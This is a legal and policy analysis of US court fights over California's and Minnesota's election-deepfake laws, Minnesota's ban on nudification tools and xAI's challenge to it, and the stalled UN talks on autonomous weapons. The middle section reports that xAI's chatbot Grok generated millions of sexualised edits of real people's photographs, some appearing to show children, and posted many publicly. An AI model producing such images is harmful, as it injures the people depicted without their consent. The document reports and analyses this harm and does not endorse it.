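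California's best legal argument was that malicious fakes resemble defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment largely does not protect. Mendez thought the resemblance was too loose. AB 2839 required only that harm be likely, and that harm could be lost votes as well as a damaged reputation. Fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie or suffered from it, but AB 2839 would have let Californians sue over a fake that deceived nobody. Mendez also cited the Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *United States v. Alvarez*, which protected a man who had lied about winning a military medal. He objected most strongly to the range of people who could sue. In his view, the law let almost anyone act as a "censorship czar", and a campaign's supporters could have used it to harass the campaign's critics.

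### The evidence of harm

Both sides agreed that a content-based law on political speech must pass strict scrutiny. California met the first requirement, a compelling interest, as Mendez accepted that political deepfakes put elections at risk. The state's main example was robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, in which a voice resembling President Biden's urged people not to vote. Its expert, the political scientist R. Michael Alvarez, said that deepfakes can change people's votes, confuse some voters into staying home, and damage trust in results. He thought the damage to trust was greatest when a fake shows an official casting doubt on the count.

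This evidence shows that election deepfakes are a danger, but not how large a danger. The New Hampshire calls were a real attempt to keep people from voting, though the opinion does not mention any election that a deepfake decided. Older laws may already cover some of the worst cases. Federal regulators fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million under caller identification rules, although a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges.

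### Why the means were too broad

AB 2839 failed the second requirement, that the state use the least restrictive means. Mendez noted that people can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. He also thought California could have relied on fact-checking, paid for public education about AI, or written a narrower law. The state had to prove that such measures would fail, but in his view it jumped to "complete censorship" instead.

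Alvarez had argued that false videos stick in people's minds and spread too fast for a government to correct. An expert for the challengers replied that X's Community Notes, which let users attach corrections to posts, and its chatbot Grok already work on a large scale. X had an interest in that conclusion, as one of the parties that filed his statement. Because the experts disagreed, the outcome depended largely on the burden of proof.

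Mendez was probably too confident about these alternatives. A correction helps only the people who see it, and a defamation case can take years. A fake released the night before a vote could do its damage before anyone replied. This is a good argument for a quick remedy against a few serious lies, but a much weaker one for letting any viewer sue for damages over a video that might lose a politician some votes.

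### The label on satire

California argued that AB 2839 did not threaten Kohls, because nobody would mistake a parody for an authentic record. But the state had earlier told the court that a voter might have believed the Harris video, and Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken some of the challengers' work for the real thing. Because good impressions sound like their subject, a more skilful parody was more likely to need the label.

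The government can violate the First Amendment by forcing people to say something as well as by silencing them. Under the rule on lettering, the label would often have filled the whole screen, and Mendez wrote that it "would kill the joke". California compared the label to the notices in campaign advertisements about who paid for them, which courts review less strictly. Mendez rejected the comparison because satire is creative work and the label would have changed the work itself.

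The objection is much stronger against this label than against labels in general. Kohls had marked his own video as parody, and it still drew a large audience. California offered to drop the rule on letter size, but Mendez replied that the remaining label would single out satirists while more harmful fakes went unmarked. That criticism is a little unfair to the legislature, which had meant to ban the more harmful fakes entirely, so the label looked perverse only once the ban was gone.

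Mendez also held that the law was unconstitutionally vague. A fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders might please that candidate's supporters and anger other voters, so its effect on "electoral prospects" depends on who watches it. When Mendez asked California's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position, so a satirist could hardly have been expected to know.

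That exchange is perhaps the best evidence that the charge of censorship was fair. "Complete censorship" is an exaggeration, because anybody could still have made the same criticism of Harris in their own voice or in an obvious cartoon. But California had restricted political speech because of its likely effect on voters, and influencing voters is usually why people speak about politics.

### What a narrower law could cover

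Mendez mentioned several rules that might be constitutional. California could forbid false statements about the time, place or method of voting, which people can check against official information. It could forbid falsehoods that actually interfere with, coerce or intimidate voters. It could also limit lawsuits to candidates who were actually harmed by unprotected false speech.

Such a law could cover calls that give voters the wrong election date. It would do little about a convincing fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, because the candidate might win damages only after losing the election. Journalists and rival campaigns would probably expose such a video within hours in a presidential race, but there might be nobody to do it in a school board race.

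The ruling is also narrower than "struck down" suggests. It stops California's attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. The order does not bind the private citizens whom the law allowed to sue, and a state court could in principle disagree with Mendez. The briefs in California's appeal concern only AB 2655, so the state seems to have accepted the decision on AB 2839.

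### X Corp. against Minnesota

Minnesota passed its own law on election deepfakes in 2023. The law makes it a crime to share a realistic fake with the intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, if the person knows it is fake or recklessly ignores the possibility. It applies during the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and after early voting begins. A first offence carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, according to FindLaw, and a repeat offence within five years can lead to five years in prison.

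X sued in April 2025, saying the law would criminalise harmless political speech and humour. The law's author, State Senator Erin Maye Quade, called it "clear and precise" and the lawsuit petty. Newsday reported that Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was "almost positive" the law would be struck down. He said the First Amendment has no exception for political lies, and that the threat of prosecution would lead platforms to delete anything that might be fake.

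Minnesota's law is harsher than AB 2839 but better drafted in some respects. It requires intent, it does not let every viewer sue, and it can apply to a flattering fake meant to win votes. It still restricts election speech based on its content, so Mendez's reasoning about fact-checking and narrower laws would count against it too. Minnesota's separate law on sexual images is probably easier to defend because it does not restrict political speech, as a discussion on MPR News (2026) pointed out.

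So far the Minnesota cases have centred on standing, the rule that a person who sues must show a real threat of injury. Kohls and a Republican state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged the law in 2024. Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend it in January 2025. She held that Kohls's labelled parodies would not deceive anyone, so the law did not threaten him, and that Franson had waited too long. The federal appeals court for the region agreed that Franson's 16-month delay was enough to deny the request, although it accepted that she had standing, according to Mealey's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026). In California, by contrast, Kohls won partly because some viewers might not recognise his work as parody.

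X ran into a similar problem in December 2025, when Judge Provinzino threw out its Section 230 claim because the company had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes to sway an election. She said X described its own role as "uninvolved", according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. That description may help X claim immunity for its users' posts, but it also makes prosecution under a law that requires intent look unlikely.

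Provinzino did not rule on the First Amendment claim, and X has since amended its lawsuit. In September 2026 Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, asked the court to dismiss the amended suit too, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, as Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports. If Ellison succeeds, the law will stay in force without a ruling on whether it is constitutional, at least until prosecutors charge someone or a challenger with better standing sues.

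## Minnesota's ban on nudification tools and xAI's free-speech challenge

In May 2026 Minnesota became the first American state to ban nudification tools themselves, rather than only the sharing of the images they produce. The law, HF 1606, makes the company behind a tool liable even if it tried to prevent the misuse. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in July, and in October a federal appeals court suspended enforcement without giving a reason. No court has yet ruled on whether the law violates the First Amendment.

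### The Grok pictures

In late December 2025 xAI gave its chatbot Grok an image-editing feature on X. Users could alter a photograph of a real person with a request such as "put her in a bikini", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), and Grok posted many of the results publicly.

The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X had earlier sued unsuccessfully over its research. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 9 January. CCDH classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.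 Of these, 101 seemed to show children. Applying the same proportions to all 4.6 million pictures gives about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The sample is easily large enough for the first figure. The second depends on 101 pictures, so sampling error could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes about people's ages.

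The definition matters more, because CCDH counted realistic pictures of people in sexual positions or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. The 3 million are therefore not all fake nudes. CCDH cautioned that it had not looked at the original photographs or checked whether anyone consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the people may have agreed to the edit or already been wearing a swimsuit.

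Other counts, however, make the episode hard to dismiss. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 pictures, and most of those people appeared to be women.

X limited the feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January and added technical blocks in the following days. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised pictures of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

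Minnesota's legislators also heard from three women, who told a House committee in February that a man they knew and trusted had made pornographic fakes of them and dozens of others. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, recounts their testimony. Guistolise was afraid to leave her house for weeks, and another of the women, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work.

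### What HF 1606 forbids

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* applies to anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app, program or other service. It forbids them to let a user nudify a picture with the service, or to nudify one on a user's behalf. It also forbids anyone to advertise a service that does either.

Under Minnesota's law, to "nudify" means to alter or generate an image of an identifiable person so that it shows an intimate part not shown in the original. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe the body part belongs to the person depicted. The law defines intimate parts as "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast". Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* notes that this definition is broader than the standard for broadcast television.

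The user who asks for the picture is not liable under HF 1606, though other laws may apply. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 from the company for each unlawful access, download or use, and the state must spend the penalties on services for crime victims. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times the damage suffered, plus punitive damages. The law does not provide for prison sentences.

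HF 1606 exempts a service if users need "technical skill" to nudify a picture with it, meaning a substantial use of technological or artistic skill and judgement by a human being. The exemption therefore covers Photoshop when someone paints over a photograph by hand, but not a chatbot that does the same job from one typed sentence. The distinction is already blurred, because Photoshop also has AI features that respond to typed requests.

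The law is a use ban, so xAI may still train and sell image models in Minnesota if they do not nudify people. But it makes no exception for consent, and a company can violate it without knowing what a user did. Lawmakers approved it 197 to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026).

### A filter that fails once

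Suppose an image generator gets a million requests in a year to undress real people, and its filter blocks all but one. The company could argue that it did not "allow" that one use, since the word suggests permission, or at least knowledge. But the law also forbids a company from nudifying a picture on behalf of a user, which a chatbot running on the company's own servers seems to do.

If so, the company owes up to $500,000 for that one picture, and the woman in it can also sue. A sensible judge would probably set a much lower penalty for such a careful company, but the company can't count on that. The maximum penalty for 1,000 failures would be $500 million. The Center Square reports that xAI's complaint gives a figure of $50 billion for a business whose users made 100,000 such images.

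The exemption for technical skill might protect the company if the one successful user had spent days finding a way around the filter. The company could then argue that its service "requires" skill to nudify anyone. That defence would weaken considerably if the user posted the method online, because others could copy it in seconds.

xAI objects that the law has no safe harbour for companies that make a good-faith effort. Texas, for comparison, makes the owner of a website or app liable if the owner knew that the person had not consented, or failed to remove the picture promptly when told about it, as Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology*, explain. The EU's ban allows a general image generator if it has adequate safeguards. The company with one failure in a million would very likely be safe under both.

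Liability without fault is defensible. American courts have long made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, however carefully the factory inspected them, because the manufacturer is best placed to reduce defects. A company that pays for every failure also has a reason to keep improving a filter that is already "reasonable".

However, the Supreme Court has been much less willing to accept this reasoning for speech. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it struck down a rule that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know their contents. The justices thought that booksellers would then sell only books they had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books too. An AI company facing the same kind of liability would likewise refuse to make lawful pictures.

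The state replies that xAI knows a good deal about what its users do. In 2026 alone the company had suspended over 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. These figures are weaker evidence than the state suggests, since catching a user afterwards is easier than stopping every picture beforehand. Minnesota's case is better supported by one of xAI's own witnesses, who said the company could switch off the image-editing feature selectively. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had already changed in Minnesota by the time of the September ruling. That makes compliance look feasible, but users may have lost some lawful edits along with the unlawful ones.

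### Who is speaking?

Before a court considers these issues, xAI has to show that it can bring a free-speech claim. A guest discussing the case on MPR News asked whether First Amendment rights in AI output belong to the technology company, the person who writes the prompt or the person who receives the result.

Minnesota says they belong to the users, if to anyone. It points out that xAI calls Grok's output "images and videos that users create", and argues that supplying a tool is not expression. It also argues that xAI cannot speak for its users, because xAI forbids them to nudify people, bans those who do, and has sued one.

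xAI relies on the overbreadth doctrine, which lets a challenger attack a speech law because of its effect on other people. It also cites the 1983 ruling against Minnesota's tax on paper and ink. The state replies that the newspaper in that case was itself a speaker.

The state's argument that xAI's interests conflict with its users' is clever but probably too narrow. Their interests conflict over fake pornography, but both would want a satirist to be able to make a picture of a shirtless governor, which HF 1606 may also forbid. In 1988 the Supreme Court let booksellers challenge a Virginia law on behalf of their customers, and a company that sells image tools is in a fairly similar position.

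Both sides also have trouble keeping their arguments consistent. If users create the pictures, Minnesota has to explain why the company should be liable for them. The state cites *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court held that companies distributing file-sharing software could be liable for their users' copyright infringement because they had encouraged it. The precedent therefore fits an app that advertises with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want" much better than it fits a general image generator whose rules forbid nudification.

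xAI has the opposite problem. HF 1606 leaves Section 230 intact, but that immunity covers only other people's material. The more xAI presents Grok's pictures as its own expression, the harder it will be to claim immunity on the ground that they belong to its users.

### A feature or a picture?

xAI calls the law content-based, because whether the company has broken it depends on what a picture shows. The state says it regulates conduct, namely whether a tool may have a certain feature. It relies on *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which a federal appeals court compared tools for breaking the digital locks on films to lock picks for burgling bookshops. Selling a lock pick expresses nothing, even if the burglar only wants to read.

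The lock-pick comparison is of limited help to the state because a lock pick opens a door whatever is behind it, while Grok produces a picture, and the banned feature can be identified only by what that picture shows. After *Chiles v. Salazar*, a judge is unlikely to accept the label "conduct" without checking what the law restricts.

Minnesota's backup argument is that the law is content-neutral because it protects privacy and dignity, whatever message a picture carries. The law treats a fake nude of a politician like one of a pop star. That at least avoids the finding of viewpoint discrimination that hurt California's election law in *Kohls v. Bonta*. But the privacy injury comes from what the picture shows, so this justification is more closely tied to content than the concern about data collection that saved the TikTok law.

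Even if xAI wins this point, the ban might survive strict scrutiny. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied that test to the state's law on "revenge porn", sexual pictures shared without the subject's consent, and upheld the law. xAI concedes that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from distributing fake nudes without consent. But the older law punished people who intentionally shared a picture without consent, and it listed exceptions. Those limits helped it survive, and HF 1606 lacks them. In its brief, the state cites *Casillas* as if such pictures had no First Amendment protection, which goes further than the court did.

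### Swimsuits, sumo wrestlers and consent

xAI asked the court to strike down the law as a whole, not just to protect one particular picture. It therefore has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The state points to fakes of real children and to obscene images, which the First Amendment does not protect. It adds that xAI has counted the illegal material on its service but has offered no figures for the lawful pictures it says it would lose. That is a real gap in xAI's evidence.

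The examples themselves are better. One is an AI picture of two heavily built politicians, Illinois governor JB Pritzker and former New Jersey governor Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. The state answers that the law exempts parody, because it covers only pictures that a reasonable person would believe. But the law's test is whether people would believe that the body part belongs to the person, not that the event happened. The law could therefore cover this picture, because many people might believe the bare chests are the politicians' own even though nobody would think the two men had taken up sumo.

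The state weakens its own claim by saying that a satirist who wants a picture of a shirtless politician may make one in a program like Photoshop, where the result "could more easily be identified as fake". That advice would be unnecessary if the AI version were clearly legal. It also doesn't help satirists who can't draw, for whom AI's main attraction is that it needs no skill.

The state openly accepts that the law is broad on swimwear. Its brief says that a competitive swimmer in Speedos has chosen to appear that way, while a fully clothed man edited into Speedos has not, and that the law covers only the second picture. This is a reasonable account of the injury. The definition matters so much to both sides because, if a court limited HF 1606 to actual nudity, the law would be easier to defend but would miss most of Grok's bikini pictures, as the EU's ban would.

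The lack of an exception for consent is the weakest part of Minnesota's case. The state says that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That doesn't address an online shop that lets customers upload a photograph and see themselves in a swimsuit they haven't bought. The customer wants the picture and nobody else need see it, but it may show an inner thigh that the original did not, and the shop could owe $500,000. The legislature could have allowed for consent, as the EU did, and the state's claim that most nudified pictures are not consensual doesn't explain why it didn't.

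### Punishing publication instead

xAI argues that HF 1606 would fail strict scrutiny because narrower laws already exist. Its main examples are Minnesota's own law on sexual deepfakes and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act. At the August hearing its lawyers said that HF 1606 should borrow its definitions from those laws and add exceptions for things like parody, according to FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*. The US Justice Department also filed in support of xAI, The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* reports.

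Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, knowingly publishing an intimate deepfake is punishable by up to two years in prison if it shows an adult and three if it shows a child. Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to act on a valid removal request. The Act burdens lawful expression much less than Minnesota's ban does, because an image generator can serve customers without checking whether each picture is legal, and prosecutors must prove what the publisher knew.

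The weakness of the federal approach is that somebody must first find the picture. The state says that more than half of victims do not know who made the fakes, and that some pictures circulate where the police can hardly reach. It compares the federal approach to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of fixing the leak. Molly Kelley, another of the women who testified in February, told FOX 9 that "the harm here is at creation", so laws on sharing do not prevent it.

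This argument is more convincing in some cases than in others. Grok posted many of its pictures publicly, so a rule about publication could have covered the explicit ones, and the worst of the episode came months before platforms had to obey the 48-hour deadline. The state is therefore a little unfair when it treats the surge of images on X as proof that the federal law had failed. But that law does not cover a fake picture of a woman in a bikini, or a man who makes fakes of 80 acquaintances and keeps them on his computer, though his victims may still suffer badly if they find out.

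A court might reply that Minnesota could punish the man for making the pictures without banning the tool. Such a law would burden less speech, although it would be hard to enforce against thousands of anonymous users. That difficulty is the state's strongest argument for a ban, and it would be most persuasive for apps that do little except undress people. A narrower ban on those apps would raise far fewer problems, but it would not have covered Grok.

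### The rulings so far

xAI sued on 27 July 2026 and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July, the day before the law took effect. Frank (2026), in *Order*, relied on the delay alone, reasoning that a company that waits nearly three months after the governor's signature is probably not facing immediate harm.

On 4 September Frank also denied a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while the case continued. He again doubted that xAI "genuinely feared irreparable harm", and he found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". The criticism of xAI's delay seems fair, because three groups of challengers to a Minnesota ban on prediction markets, due to take effect on the same day as the nudification law, had sued early enough for the court to consider their requests before then. But xAI's delay is not evidence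 that the law is constitutional. Frank called the constitutional issues "complex", according to Gizmodo, and said he would consider them fully when he ruled on the state's motion to dismiss.

Frank then refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, Miller (2026) reported on 9 September in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*. But on 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, granted xAI an injunction in a single sentence that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

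The order was somewhat surprising. In the election deepfake case, the same court had found that Mary Franson's delay undercut the "sense of urgency" such requests need, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). But xAI had waited less than three months, compared with Franson's 16. Judges usually consider an appeal's chances before they grant this kind of relief, so they probably saw some merit in xAI's appeal. But the appeal is about Frank's refusal to grant an injunction, and the judges may have disagreed with him only about the delay.

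It is also unclear whom the order protects. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) says that the court put the law on hold, but xAI had originally asked Frank to stop enforcement only against xAI, and the attorney general is the only defendant. Other nudification services may still face penalties, and a woman who sues xAI herself might argue that the order does not bind her. No later ruling seems to have changed this by early December 2026.

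### What the courts still have to decide

No court has decided whether xAI has speech rights in Grok's pictures or may rely on its users' rights. Courts also have not decided whether strict or intermediate scrutiny applies to HF 1606, or whether a state may penalise an AI company for a picture it did not know about and had tried to prevent.

The meaning of "intimate part" is also unsettled. The state has suggested that the federal judges ask the Minnesota Supreme Court to interpret it. If that court excluded men's chests and ordinary swimwear, xAI would lose some of its best examples because the images of sumo wrestlers would be legal, but many of the bikini pictures would be legal too.

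Minnesota's legislature could amend the ban without waiting for any of this. An exception for consent and a defence for companies with good safeguards would answer two of xAI's strongest objections and still let the state act against an app that makes fake nude images of anyone on request.

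## The attempt to prohibit autonomous weapons by treaty

A treaty against autonomous weapons needs the consent of governments that want to build them. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014, according to ThePrint. In November 2026 they agreed to work on a text for two more years, but did not agree to make it binding.

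### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own after someone activates it. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years on a definition. Its draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), describes a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A person may still launch the weapon and specify the kind of target. Some of these weapons are decades old, such as naval guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. An ordinary armed drone is not autonomous, because its pilot chooses each target over a radio link.

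A weapon is harder to classify when a person has chosen the target only roughly. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the final wording in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Under his explanation, an officer who picks out one column of tanks has chosen the targets, even if the weapon finds its own way to them. An officer who sends a weapon to attack any tank in a valley has left the choice to the weapon, which therefore counts as autonomous. The chair added that the test is what a system can do, not what its makers designed it for, so a drone with an autonomous mode counts even if the manufacturer expected pilots to fly it.

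Most governments that want a treaty favour forbidding some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The 2025 draft forbids using weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs how armies fight. It also forbids using a weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires. For other weapons, the draft calls on states to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. People must be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and it must not significantly change its own mission without human involvement.

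A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles on the open sea would easily meet these conditions. A swarm of drones sent over a city for a week to attack anyone carrying a rifle probably would not, because nobody could predict whom it would kill. In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the laws of war, asked for a stricter rule that would ban all autonomous weapons that target people.

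The draft's prohibitions would add little, because they cover weapons that nobody can use lawfully, and using those is already illegal. Its regulations would add more, because humanitarian law sets no fixed limit on how long an autonomous weapon may search for targets or how large an area it may search.

### The ban on blinding lasers

Supporters of a treaty often point out that states have banned a weapon before armies used it widely. In the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers from a distance, and by 1995 a Chinese manufacturer was offering one for sale. The United States had resisted a ban but changed its policy a few weeks before that year's CCW review conference, which adopted the ban as Protocol IV on 13 October 1995.

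The protocol forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. It does not cover accidental blinding by a rangefinder or lasers aimed at cameras. It also does not forbid states to develop or possess blinding lasers, and it provides for no inspections. Even so, no army is known to have used them on a large scale since.

Armies could give up blinding lasers fairly easily. They already had rifles to stop enemy soldiers, and they could keep the lasers they valued for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Most people could also see at once what was wrong with a weapon designed to blind soldiers for life.

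Autonomy is a way of controlling many different weapons, and it has great military value. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, as both sides in Ukraine have found, but a drone that picks its own targets can keep operating without that link. States may also have less time than they had in 1995. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) cites a growing number of reports that armies already use autonomous weapons in battle. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), however, reports that activists know of a few instances but that wide use has not begun.

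The definitions also differ. Protocol IV defines the weapons it bans by what their designers intended, which left every other laser legal. The expert group chose a definition based on what a weapon can do. This is harder to evade, but it covers many more weapons and so gives more governments a reason to object.

### The General Assembly and the September report

The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. This rule alone cannot explain the present deadlock, because it also applied in 1995.

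Supporters therefore also went to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold talks on autonomous weapons in New York. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a further resolution by 156 votes to 5, and this time the United States joined Russia in opposing it. The opponents are isolated, but General Assembly resolutions do not oblige any state to give up a weapon.

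The expert group in Geneva adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. The report is dated 4 September, but the diplomats finished in the early hours of the 5th. They spent nearly 15 hours on the final day revising it behind closed doors, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. American and Russian diplomats had the group remove a requirement that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a reference to ethical considerations, and a rule that people must review targets identified by AI before an attack. Each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that the smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

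The report kept a definition, a statement that humanitarian law applies, and a requirement for control and human judgement. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that governments described the report very differently at a preparatory meeting the following week. The American delegate called the passages on human judgement a critical advance and asked for several more years of expert work. Austria complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute, and said that another round of discussion would settle nothing. France listed what was still missing, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission.

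Russia told the meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. China sounded more flexible, welcoming the report and asking for a next step acceptable to everyone, but it has long defined the weapons it would forbid very narrowly. One of the five characteristics it listed in a 2018 paper was that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, a feature few generals would want.

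### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. A coalition of 50 states wanted an expert group to negotiate a protocol during 25 days of meetings in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for binding rules. By midweek, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating such rules, JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

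*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and relied partly on what delegates told him. In his account, the majority began with a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, then offered an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, they proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the words about prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

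The expert group will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. There was no vote. Accounts differ on who was responsible for the outcome. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), drawing on The Guardian, focuses on Russia, while JURIST says the United States also opposed a treaty mandate and preferred voluntary rules. Both seem right, since Russia fought over the wording in the final hours but the United States had wanted much the same result.

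The agreement is a small step, though the Swiss ambassador who presided called it a "significant step forward". It changes the group's mandate from formulating the elements of an instrument to writing the instrument itself, but any party can still prevent the instrument from becoming law.

Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No country could veto such a treaty, but any country could decline to join, as the United States, Russia and China did with both earlier treaties. Several of Russia's neighbours have also recently left the mine treaty because they fear an invasion. A treaty without the main military powers could still discourage companies from selling autonomous weapons and banks from financing them, but it would probably do little to restrain those powers in a war.

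### The arguments against a ban

Russia's main argument is that existing law is enough. Commanders must already distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Critics usually reply that these rules assume a person who weighs the facts of each attack. If a commander launches a weapon that selects its target three days later, it is unclear who made that judgement or whom a court could punish if it was wrong.

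The events of September make Russia's argument less convincing. The ICRC (2026) had argued that the draft's language on predictability and reliability helped implement the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. If that is right, Russia and the United States would have lost little by keeping that language. Their insistence on removing it suggests they thought it would constrain them. But they may have worried that "predictable" is too vague a standard for a weapon that has to respond to an enemy.

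Another argument is that machines may make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Software does not panic or take revenge, and Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. That may be true, but the total harm also depends on how often armies attack. Hypothetically, human crews who hit the wrong target in 2% of 100 strikes would make two mistakes. An autonomous system with an error rate of 0.5% would make ten if its speed and low cost led the army to carry out 2,000 strikes. One flaw could also affect every copy of the software at once. Both points are good reasons to require realistic tests, though neither justifies banning a system that has proved safer in them.

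Opponents also say that rivals will cheat, an objection that applies to any moratorium but is stronger here. The blinding-laser protocol had no inspectors either, but a secret stock of blinding lasers would not have decided a war, whereas a secret fleet of drones that keep working under heavy jamming might. The two-part proposal partly answers this objection, because it would let a country keep autonomous defences against missiles and drones, and develop autonomous weapons that stay within the limits. This answer is weaker for a country losing a war to an enemy with no such limits.

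Verification is probably the hardest problem. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone that needs a pilot's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could quickly turn one into the other. Governments are reluctant to show their code to foreigners. Türkiye insisted in September that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

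Supporters reply that states could keep tamper-resistant records showing who approved each strike, and produce them when somebody alleges a violation. A government could forge the records or refuse to hand them over, so this would be much less reliable than counting missiles. But many of the laws of war have no inspections. They work, as far as they do, because armies train their soldiers to follow them and governments dislike being caught breaking them. A country therefore has a strong reason not to stake its survival on a treaty without inspections, but that is a weaker argument for having no rules.

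### The strike on a school in Minab

All these arguments concern weapons that choose their own targets. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used Palantir's Maven software, which helps officers find and select targets. A strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children. In November, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that Maven had helped American forces hit over 1,000 targets in a day.

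Accounts differ on how far AI contributed to the deaths. Press reports citing American officials attribute them to old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but approving the school as a target may have taken longer, because many officers work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war. Outdated information can also lead to deaths without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers used old maps and located the wrong building.

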